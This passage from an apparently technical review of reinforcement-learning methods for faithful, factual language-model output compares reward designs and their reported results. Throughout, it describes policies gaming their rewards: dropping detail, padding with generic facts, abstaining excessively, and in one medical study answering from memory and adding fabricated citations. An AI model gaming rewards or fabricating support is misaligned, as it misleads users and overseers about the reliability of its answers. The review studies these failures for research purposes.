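Smaller models gave up more detail to earn the reward. When Roit and colleagues used the strong setting on a 220-million-parameter T5, its summaries were half as long as the references. They suggest that a small anchor model penalises uninformative summaries less heavily than a large one, which makes the KL penalty a weaker safeguard.

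They also compared their reward with general human preferences. On a collection of Reddit posts, the classifier passed 94.1% of summaries from their model after imitation, 94.6% from an earlier model that other researchers had trained on human preferences, and 99.4% from their model after training on the entailment reward. The three models scored 74.3, 74.2 and 77.6 on a separate measure based on question answering. Training on preferences about overall quality does not seem to have improved faithfulness here, though no human raters checked these summaries.

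### CANOE: questions with known answers

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes CANOE, a method that trains models on invented reading exercises whose answers a program can check. Because CANOE doesn't use a classifier, it avoids the classifier's blind spots.

Each exercise starts from a fact in Wikidata, a public database, such as "Super Mario – country of origin – Japan". GPT-4o writes a short passage containing the fact and a question about it. The last item, "Japan", is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The 10,000 exercises come in four types:

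- **Straightforward** (2,000): the passage states the answer.
- **Reasoning-required** (2,000): the answer depends on a chain of two to four facts.
- **Inconsistent** (1,000): several passages about different facts appear in random order, and the model has to find the relevant ones.
- **Counterfactual** (5,000): GPT-4o replaces the true answer with a similar but false one before writing the passage.

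A counterfactual passage might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that answers "Paris" has relied on memory instead of the passage, and the program marks it wrong. A passage that placed the tower in Paris could not reveal this, because the model would give the same answer from memory or from the passage.

If the program rewarded only short answers, the policy would have no incentive to write anything else. When the researchers tried this with ordinary GRPO, the model began to answer every request with fragments from the passage, and it summarised an article about the comedy business as "Comedy clubs."

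Their solution, Dual-GRPO, has the policy write some reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. Three rewards, each worth 0 or 1, are added together:

1. The accuracy reward requires the short answer to match the correct one exactly.
2. The proxy reward tests the long answer. The model receives the question again with the long answer in place of the passage, and the reward is 1 if it then gives the correct short answer.
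3. The format reward requires all three parts to appear between the right tags.

In an invented example, a model produces four outputs to the question "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" from a passage in which the answer is Rome. All four outputs have the right format.

| Long answer | Short answer | Accuracy | Proxy | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | Rome | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.90 |
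| The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, is in Rome. | Rome | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.90 |
| The Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark. | Rome | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.30 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.51 |

The third output loses the proxy point because its long answer doesn't name a city. A model reading it would have to guess, and would probably guess Paris. GRPO applies each advantage to every token of the output, so failing this check on one or two words makes the whole long answer less probable.

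The second output shows the limit of the method. The date 1889 is not in the passage, but it doesn't stop a reader from finding the city, so training reinforces the date along with the rest of the output.

Si and colleagues tested CANOE on 11 sets of tasks. Averages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, calculated from their results, look like this:

| Model | Short answers correct | Long answers fully supported | Quality of long answers |
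|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | 51.9% | 66.6% | 64.3% |
| Supervised training on the same exercises | 52.0% | 63.9% | – |
| GRPO, short answers only | 66.6% | – | 23.5% |
| CANOE | 73.1% | 74.6% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 79.7% | 92.4% |

The long-answer tasks were news summaries, simplified Wikipedia sentences and detailed answers to questions. MiniCheck judged whether the passage supported each response, and a single unsupported statement made the response a failure. GPT-4o graded the quality of the responses. MiniCheck had no part in the reward, so the eight-point gain in long answers is more convincing than a similar gain on a training reward. Supervised training on the same exercises made long answers slightly worse, so the exercises alone don't explain the gain.

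The counterfactual passages also improved results on tests that don't resemble them. When the researchers replaced these passages with true ones, the score for long answers fell from 74.6% to 69.7%.

The paper's main claim, that CANOE outperforms GPT-4o, holds only for short answers, and mostly because of tests with false passages. On ConFiQA, where the passages contradict well-known facts, CANOE got 80.9% right and GPT-4o 42.7%. GPT-4o led by 57.8% to 51.7% on questions with ordinary retrieved passages, and it also led on all three long-answer tasks. Some users might prefer a model that refuses to repeat a false claim from a passage, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, although the refusal would be wrong under the definition of faithfulness used here.

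Another limitation is that every exercise has an answer. The policy never earns the accuracy reward by saying that the passage doesn't contain one, so training may make it too willing to answer. One of the paper's examples suggests this. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, a Qwen model without CANOE training replied that the passages didn't specify. The version trained with CANOE found a character in an American sitcom who shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates, and suggested that the word might be common at Greek celebrations. Si and colleagues present this as an improvement, and the answer is probably true, but one line in a sitcom is weak evidence for it.

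The policy could also satisfy the proxy reward by copying the whole passage as its long answer. The 2025 preprint of *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* reports that an early attempt to discourage this with an added length reward made no significant difference to performance.

### REFO: learning from successive versions of the same model

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, also teach models to rely on the passage rather than memory, but they use a faithfulness scorer and DPO. In each of five rounds, the model answers 1,000 search questions both with and without the relevant passage, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer written with the passage. The model then trains on pairs in which its latest answer is preferred to the previous version's. The researchers use an off-the-shelf scorer to discard any pair in which the preferred answer doesn't score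 sufficiently higher than the other.

On NQ-Swap, which tests models on passages with altered answers, Llama 3's score rose from 73.5% to 90.1%. Gains varied widely between models. On the hardest part of ConFiQA, Llama 3 rose from 33.7% to 74.0%, but Qwen2.5 only from 40.2% to 43.2%. These tests check whether the response contains the expected words, so they don't measure whether the passages support the rest of it.

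### Preference pairs for summaries

A program can't check a summary against a single correct answer, so two projects from 2026 built pairs of better and worse summaries for DPO, one by repairing bad summaries and the other by damaging good ones.

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a plain summary for the patient. A detector marks suspicious phrases in the model's draft and the model revises them. This repeats until the detector finds nothing or the model reaches a fixed number of attempts. The final version becomes the preferred summary and the first draft becomes the rejected one.

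The researchers tried two detectors. One, MedCAT, links medical terms in the record and the summary to a database of concepts. The other is a language model prompted with annotation guidelines. Two clinicians marked the errors in each summary without knowing which model had written it, and settled their disagreements. They also rated the writing from 1 to 5 on consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

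| Version | Unsupported details | Contradictions | Total errors | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.79 |
| Imitating clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.75 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.22 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.27 |
| Preference training with MedCAT pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.16 |

Preference training roughly halved the errors, and the trained model needed no detector or revision. For comparison, GPT-5 made 36 errors without special training.

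Training models to imitate clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors, probably for the same reason that imitation fails on XSum. Clinicians draw on more than the hospital account when they write to patients, so their summaries contain details that the account lacks.

Preference training reduced only unsupported details, while the number of contradictions stayed at eight. The preferred summaries don't seem to be the cause, because MedCAT-guided revision left only one contradiction when the researchers tested it directly. The model may have learned to add less without learning to read the record more accurately. However, the totals are so small that a few errors either way would change this pattern, and the difference between 29 and 22 could easily be chance.

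Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues also tested two smaller models. One clinician counted errors, and a language model judged quality. Errors fell from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 and from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3.

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) build preference pairs by adding errors to good summaries. Their system replaces names, dates and similar details with false ones, then uses a language model to paraphrase one or more sentences and add unsupported information. The original is the preferred summary and the altered copy is the rejected one, so the method needs no hallucination detector to build the pairs.

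The effect of training depended on how much the system changed the summary. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 72% of statements were supported before training. Training raised this to 77% when the system had altered the details and paraphrased a single sentence, but lowered it to 71% when the system had paraphrased at least half of the summary. Lakara and colleagues think that heavy rewriting makes the two summaries differ in style, so the model learns the style instead of the facts.

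The benefit also shrank as models grew. These are the shares of supported statements, as graded by GPT-4o, for four sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Untrained | Supervised training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

For models with 3 billion or more parameters, DPO did no better than supervised training on the good summaries. One possible reason is that larger models rarely make errors as crude as a swapped name, so they learn little from these pairs. Pairs that contain the model's own mistakes, like the clinical ones, don't have this problem.

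GPT-4o's grades deserve some caution because people didn't rate the trained models' own summaries. Lakara and colleagues did check the grades on RAGTruth, where summaries that people had marked as hallucinated averaged 81% and clean ones 97%, so the grades track human labels. But the researchers also used GPT-4o's grades on a validation set to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the grades aren't a fully independent measure of those models.

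### What each kind of reward can teach

An entailment classifier and a rule such as CANOE's proxy reward fail on different answers. Suppose the passage is again the news item about high winds, and the question is which day the Eiffel Tower closed.

| Long answer | Entailment reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| The tower closed on Tuesday. | High | 1 |
| The tower closed on Thursday. | Low | 0 |
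| The tower closed to visitors. | High | 0 |
| The tower, which opened in 1889, closed on Tuesday. | Low, unless the classifier overlooks the year | 1 |

The proxy reward penalises the vague third answer, which the entailment reward allows. Roit and colleagues' policy became vague in the same way when it dropped details to satisfy the classifier. The entailment reward can penalise the unsupported year in the fourth answer. The proxy reward never will, even with more questions about each passage, because those questions only test whether an answer contains what it should and can't detect anything added.

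A rule-based reward also needs a known answer, which is why CANOE trains on short synthetic passages. A classifier can grade a summary of any document, even an unlabelled one. But if the classifier relies on its own knowledge, it will accept true statements that aren't in the document, and a policy trained against it will learn to keep them. Counterfactual passages like CANOE's could reveal this fault before training. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the classifier accepts a summary that says Paris, it isn't relying on the passage.

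One reward can combine both kinds of check. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* describes a system for answering questions about advertising, trained with GRPO on rewards for faithfulness, style, safety and valid web addresses. A program can test whether an address works, while faithfulness and style usually need a model's judgement. Adding these rewards together brings back the problem that HARPO's gate was meant to solve, because good style and working links can make up for an unsupported claim.

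## Training open-ended answers against retrieved evidence

People often ask a chatbot for information without supplying a document. If someone asks for a short history of the Eiffel Tower, the policy answers from what it learned in training, and the reward system has to find evidence afterward. This reward measures factuality instead of faithfulness.

### What searching adds

When the evidence is a supplied document, a detail missing from it counts against the text, but a detail missing from web search results is harder to judge. If an answer says the tower's lifts broke down one morning in 1994 and the search finds nothing about it, the policy may have invented the breakdown, or the breakdown may be real but missing from the retrieved pages. The designer has to decide whether such claims should earn or lose reward, and the methods below differ most on this point.

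*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method in which the policy splits its own answers into statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. It labels a statement "vague" if the retrieved text doesn't show whether it is true, and vague statements receive a negative reward, as false ones do. On three test sets, the average share of accurate statements in the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 63.9% to 68.6%. Penalising vague statements discourages invention, but it also discourages true statements about subjects that Wikipedia covers badly.

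The search can also return the wrong pages, such as ones about a different person with the same name or one with last year's opening hours. The scorer then scores the answer wrongly even if it interprets the pages correctly, and training reinforces the mistake.

Searching for evidence can also slow GRPO training. VeriScore, which searches separately for each claim, originally took about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cut this to less than five seconds on average by extracting claims from all the sentences at once, running the searches in parallel, and verifying the claims in batches. The training run needed scores for roughly 16,000 answers, four to each of about 4,000 prompts. Checking these one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each and less than a day at five seconds each. To reach this speed, the run used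 32 of its 72 high-end GPUs to extract and verify claims.

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran the web searches before training. For each prompt, they used an existing answer as a Google query and stored up to ten of the resulting pages. During training, a keyword search selected eight passages from those pages, and a 32-billion-parameter model compared them with the policy's whole answer in one pass. This processed answers two to four times as fast as checking claim by claim. The drawback is that the pages were retrieved using the existing answer, so if the policy mentions something that answer didn't, they may contain no evidence to check it against.

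### Rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason at length before answering. Their reward for an answer is:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

- T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the retrieved evidence supports.
- W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one that the untrained model wrote, and 0 otherwise.
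- λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms.

An output that doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets a reward of −1 instead. The scorer checks only the answer, so the reasoning can include a doubtful fact without lowering the reward.

The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported. Adding 1 to T avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. Used alone, this term would encourage very short answers, because stating one fact correctly is much easier than stating fifty. The second term therefore rewards the number of supported claims. The logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before, so going from 1 supported claim to 3 adds as much reward as going from 19 to 39.

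The third term is included because an answer can be accurate and detailed without being relevant. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a policy who Leon Wildes was. It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A policy that recited the same accurate encyclopedia article for every question would also score well on the first two terms.

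The researchers tried several combinations of the terms. The results are averages over six question sets, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
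| First and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| First and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The fourth row is the paper's main model. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, was 23.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. (The six separate figures for the untrained model average 24.1 supported claims, not 23.5, which would make the increase about 20%.)

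This model was trained with λ at 0, so the term designed to encourage detail did not affect the main result. The number of supported claims still increased, probably because the first term, F / (T + 1), also favours longer answers. Amatya and colleagues point out that this term rises with the number of claims when the supported share stays the same. A fully supported answer scores 0.50 if it makes one claim and 0.97 if it makes 29.

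The relevance term made the clearest difference. When the model was trained without it, GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not, even though they contained twice as many unsupported claims. With only the detail term added, the answers scored better on both accuracy measures, but GPT-4o judged them worse because the policy padded them with true but general statements.

Reinforcement learning produced only part of the reduction in hallucination. Before it began, the researchers had the model imitate the most accurate of its own sampled answers, which by itself raised the supported share to 55.9%. Adding DPO, which learns from stored pairs of answers, raised it to 67.8%, almost the same as the main model. But the DPO model's answers had fewer supported claims (25.7), and its win rate was only 37.8%. GRPO's advantage was therefore that it produced fuller and more useful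 answers.

The gains also varied between question sets. On the hardest set, Factory-Hard, the share of claims that were supported rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. On LongFact and FAVA, the share rose by about 20 percentage points, but the number of supported claims barely changed.

For the final tests, the researchers extracted and verified claims with different models from those used in the reward, and they used a much stronger judge. This reduces the risk that the policy had merely adapted to one set of models, but the tests still followed VeriScore's procedure. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which the researchers said would cost an estimated $4 per answer. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with a tenth of the training and didn't see the same gains.

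### Binary RAR: one contradiction fails the answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a much simpler rule, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR:

- 1 if the scorer finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages
- 0 if it finds any

The scorer's instructions allow information that is missing from the passages, as long as nothing contradicts it. This protects true but obscure claims, which a reward based on support would penalise, but it also lets invented claims through. The story about the lifts in 1994 would pass whether or not it happened, unless one of the passages contradicted it. Because the team stored the pages in advance, the scorer is least likely to catch invented claims on subjects those pages don't cover.

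Two answers to the request for a history of the Eiffel Tower show how the rules differ. Answer A makes ten claims, of which the evidence supports eight and contradicts two. Answer B makes two claims, and the evidence supports both.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported share, F / T | 8/10 = 0.80 | 2/2 = 1.00 | B |
| F / (T + 1) | 8/11 = 0.73 | 2/3 = 0.67 | A |
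| log(1 + F) | ln 9 = 2.20 | ln 3 = 1.10 | A |
| Binary rule | 0 | 1 | B |

The first two rows differ only by the 1 in the denominator, but they rank the answers in opposite order. The 1 has the same effect as adding one unsupported claim to each answer, which lowers B's score by a third and A's by only an eleventh. The effect shrinks quickly as answers get longer. If B had contained three supported claims, it would score 0.75 and rank above A.

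The relevance term could reverse the order again. With the weights of Meta's main model, A leads by 0.06 without this term, which adds 0.1 if the judge prefers an answer to the reference answer. B would score higher if the judge preferred B, but not A, to the reference answer.

Now suppose the evidence doesn't mention A's two faulty claims, rather than contradicting them. The first three rows stay the same, but under the binary rule A's score rises from 0 to 1 and the two answers tie. An answer made up entirely of invented claims that no retrieved passage mentions would also score 1.

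The binary rule also gives no credit for partial improvement. If A corrected one of its two contradicted claims, it would still score 0. The policy can learn from such a prompt only if at least one answer in its group has no detectable contradiction, and the easiest way to produce an answer like that is to make fewer claims.

### What Binary RAR changed

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts from real chatbot conversations. They tested the models' long answers on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. The table gives the share of the larger model's claims that lack support.

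| Reward | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% |

The paper gives two starting points for long answers. The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% described in its introduction is for biographies alone. The headline reduction of 39.3% is the relative fall in the average, from 61.9% to 37.5%. Calculating the reduction from these two figures gives 39.4% because of rounding.

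This test was stricter than the reward because it counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, even if nothing contradicted it. If the policy had learned to replace contradicted claims with unverifiable ones, the hallucination rate would have stayed high. The fall in that rate is therefore good evidence that the policy did not rely mainly on this loophole, at least on these subjects.

The policy improved mainly by making fewer claims. Its biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. In the Meta result, by contrast, the policy made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. The binary rule doesn't reward detail, so only the KL penalty discourages very short answers.

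For short questions, the average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The two test sets were PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The models could reply "I don't know". The published rates imply this breakdown:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
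| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On both sets, the whole reduction in wrong answers came from abstentions, and correct answers became slightly less common. The policy chose fairly well when to abstain, since its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers told it to guess every time, it did as well as before training, so training hadn't erased knowledge.

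### An uneven comparison

The two rewards differ most strikingly on AlpacaEval, the test of general helpfulness. The 8-billion-parameter model's drop under GRPO, described earlier, came from training with the VeriScore reward. Its score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, a relative drop of 22.8%, even though the researchers stopped the run at 1,000 steps, about half the usual length, to limit the damage. With Binary RAR, the score fell only to 53.9, a relative drop of 1.4%.

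Chen, Asai and colleagues say the VeriScore reward follows the Meta work, which first appeared earlier in 2025. But they describe it only as the percentage of claims that are supported, and mention no detail or relevance term. The Meta team added the relevance term to prevent a loss of helpfulness, and in their experiments it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The 22.8% fall is therefore evidence against rewarding only the percentage of supported claims, but much weaker evidence against the full Meta reward.

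In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models separately with Binary RAR and with a VeriScore reward that included detail and relevance. The average supported share never differed by more than 2.4 points between the two rewards, and neither was consistently ahead.

Neither reward improved accuracy much in these runs. The share of supported claims for Qwen3-8B was 60.2% before training, 60.3% with the VeriScore reward and 62.7% with Binary RAR. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it stayed at about 63% with either reward. Llama's recall, which measures whether an answer contains enough supported claims, rose from 67.7% to about 81%, so its answers contained more claims without becoming more accurate. Luo and colleagues were comparing these rewards with their own method and had little incentive to tune them, so their results may understate how well the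 rewards work.

### Requiring support for every claim

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter binary rule that also penalizes unverifiable claims. An answer gets 1 only if reference pages, which the policy can't see while it writes, support every claim in it. To discourage bare answers, the reward subtracts up to 0.2 for giving little information. The deduction is small, so a minimal answer with no errors still gets 0.8, while a detailed one with a single unsupported claim gets 0 or less.

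Training raised the share of LongFact answers in which every claim was correct from 38% to about 74% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 11.2 in one version and to 14.7 in another, which also had to summarise its reasoning for the scorer to check.

On a set of biography questions, the share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%. However, the researchers counted refusals as fully correct because they contain no claims, and the trained models refused about 30% of these questions. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from refusals, and without them the share would be closer to 14%.

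### Setting a price for "I don't know"

Binary RAR has no special rule for abstention, but "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. A policy that declined every question would therefore get the maximum reward. In practice, the KL penalty discourages this, and when every answer in a group is correct, the rewards are equal and don't push the policy towards abstaining.

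*TruthRL* scores abstentions separately from wrong answers, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model judges each answer against a known correct one, so this reward needs an answer key and suits short questions. The penalty for errors is the same one point as in Kalai and colleagues' exam analogy, so the policy does best to answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.5.

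GRPO can apply this rule without any estimate of p. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a question:

| Attempts | Rewards | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | −1, −1, 0, 0 | +1.00 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | 1, −1, −1, 0 | +0.30 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | 1, 1, −1, 0 | −0.30 |

An abstention earns 0, so it scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. As the policy gets better at a kind of question, the same reward starts to discourage abstaining on it.

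The researchers trained their models on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark that comes with retrieved web pages. In the main experiment, the models could read those pages before answering. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%. Roughly two-thirds of the reduction in wrong answers therefore came from abstaining more, and a third from getting more questions right. The paper's truthfulness score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. A reward that treated abstentions as wrong produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also twice as many wrong ones (39.5%), and the model almost never abstained.

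The researchers also changed the reward for abstaining. The second column gives the value of p at which the expected reward for answering, 2p − 1, equals the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if p is above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

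Raising the setting from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and correct answers by another 6.1. The second tradeoff might be acceptable for a hospital, but probably not for a general search assistant.

Refusal can become excessive even when a refusal scores 0. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered without retrieved pages, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% on average over four benchmarks. Correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and the model abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, the number of correct answers fell by more than half.

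A poor scorer makes excessive abstention much worse. When the researchers replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based check, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording, so abstaining earned more reward on average than answering. Any reward that penalises unsupported claims could have the same effect if the search often fails to find evidence for true claims.

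Policies also learn to refuse questions sooner than they learn to answer them correctly. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment, one model's wrong answers to trivia questions dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, but its accuracy began to climb only later. Stopping training early could therefore produce a model that refuses more questions without answering many more correctly.

Refusing outright works particularly badly for long answers. When Luo and colleagues applied an existing abstention method to them, Qwen3-8B's VeriScore, which combines accuracy with the number of supported claims, fell from 65.6 to 30.2. If a model asked for a history of the Eiffel Tower is sure of the opening date but unsure about the lifts, refusing the whole request also withholds the date.

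## Rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reward based only on the answer still changes that reasoning, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the policy generated.

Suppose the evidence is the news item about the Eiffel Tower, which closed on Tuesday and should reopen on Thursday. The question is how many days after the closure the operator expects to reopen it, and the policy writes:

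> The tower closed on Wednesday. The operator expects to reopen it on Friday. Friday is two days after Wednesday, so the answer is two.

The answer is right, so it gets the full reward, and the update makes both wrong days more probable. If another attempt gave the right days but miscounted and answered "three", the update would make two correct statements less probable.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of faithful reasoning. A step has context faithfulness if the supplied evidence supports it, and process faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might remember an answer and then write steps that quote the document, which would give those steps context faithfulness but not process faithfulness. The rewards in this section target context faithfulness, which a scorer can judge from the text and the evidence alone.

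### How often right answers follow unsupported steps

*GRACE* is a collection of reasoning traces, the complete chains of reasoning that ten models wrote while answering questions. Some questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and others are logic problems from exams such as the LSAT. Three language models labelled about 640,000 steps as supported or unsupported. Pham and colleagues built a training set of 29,612 steps, mostly from traces on which the three models agreed.

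For the test set, they chose traces on which the models disagreed. Two pairs of human annotators each took half of the traces, and both members of a pair labelled every step independently before a fifth person settled their disagreements. Agreement on whether a step was supported or unsupported was high for such difficult cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. The set has 2,044 steps from 437 traces.

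Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This is not the share of all right answers that rest on bad reasoning, and the figure might differ on a test set of ordinary traces. Some of the unsupported steps are fairly harmless. In one trace, a model added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but missing from the passages. In another, the model misread a legal principle in its first step and corrected itself in the second. A reward that counts supported steps would penalise that first step, even though a reader would want the correction.

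Small models' reasoning can be far less faithful than their answers suggest. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions about news articles. An LLM judge found that the articles supported 67% of the model's answers, but that only 6% of its reasoning traces had no unsupported sentences. Counting only the sentences that most affected the answer raised the share of such traces to 39%.

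To test whether such errors matter, the researchers took traces with right answers and told GPT-5.2 to write new, misleading questions around the unsupported sentences. They kept the hardest of every five questions, and the model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of those. The errors can therefore lead to unfaithful answers later, but the test doesn't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

### What answer-only rewards do to the reasoning

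Pham and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, using two rewards. The first was the word overlap (F1) between the policy's answer and the correct one. The second added the share of steps that a step-level reward model labelled as supported. This reward model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on the *GRACE* training set.

| Model | Reward | Answer F1, exams | Answer F1, Wikipedia | Step faithfulness, Qwen judge | Step faithfulness, Gemma judge |
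|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None (untrained) | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4 billion | None (untrained) | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8 billion | None (untrained) | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
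| | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer-only reward, the smallest model's score on the Wikipedia questions more than doubled while its reasoning became less faithful. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning also got slightly worse, but the 4-billion-parameter model's did not. Adding the step reward gave the best result in every column at every size, though the larger models gained only one to three points in faithfulness.

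The two judges were Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Qwen3.5-27B and another Gemma 4 model had also helped label the step reward model's training data, so the judges' agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between judges unrelated to the labeling models. People didn't label the trained models' steps.

When Nie and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with a reward that scored only its answers, the answers became more faithful, but the share of traces with fully supported reasoning fell.

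The largest decline was in medicine. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, write a summary of the evidence with citations, and then answer. They call a claim in the summary fabricated if it has no citation or the cited text doesn't support it. After supervised training, the model's accuracy was 69.6% and its fabrication rate was 16.5%. Reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward raised accuracy to 74.6% but nearly doubled the fabrication rate, to 31.8%.

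Chen and colleagues think the model learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. They tested this by replacing the retrieved passages with passages about other questions. Accuracy fell by 8.4 points for the supervised model but only 5.2 points for the answer-only model, which suggests that training had made it less dependent on what it retrieved. A version trained with a faithfulness reward lost 16.6 points. Unlike checking each claim against its citation, this test gives evidence about how the model reached its answers. It also shows a drawback of relying on retrieved evidence. With irrelevant passages, the more faithful model was right less often than the answer-only one (58.5% against 69.4%).

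### Two ways to assign credit to a step

Averaging step scores into one reward, as in the *GRACE* experiment, still gives every token in a trace the same advantage. Two methods published in February 2026, both called FaithRL, instead treat supported and unsupported steps differently within a trace. One is by Nie and colleagues, and the other is by Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*.

Nie and colleagues use HHEM-2.1, a small checker, as the step-level reward model. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence in the reasoning gets a reward of 1 and each unsupported one gets −1. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1, regardless of the checker's output.

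Gui and colleagues first calculate a standard GRPO advantage for the whole trace, then adjust it for each step. If the advantage is positive, supported steps keep all of it and unsupported steps keep only a fraction, α. If it is negative, unsupported steps keep all of it and supported steps keep only the fraction α. Setting α to 0 gave the best results, and it excludes the scaled-down steps from the update.

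The table shows how each method changes the probability of a step, assuming that right answers score above the group's average and wrong ones below it.

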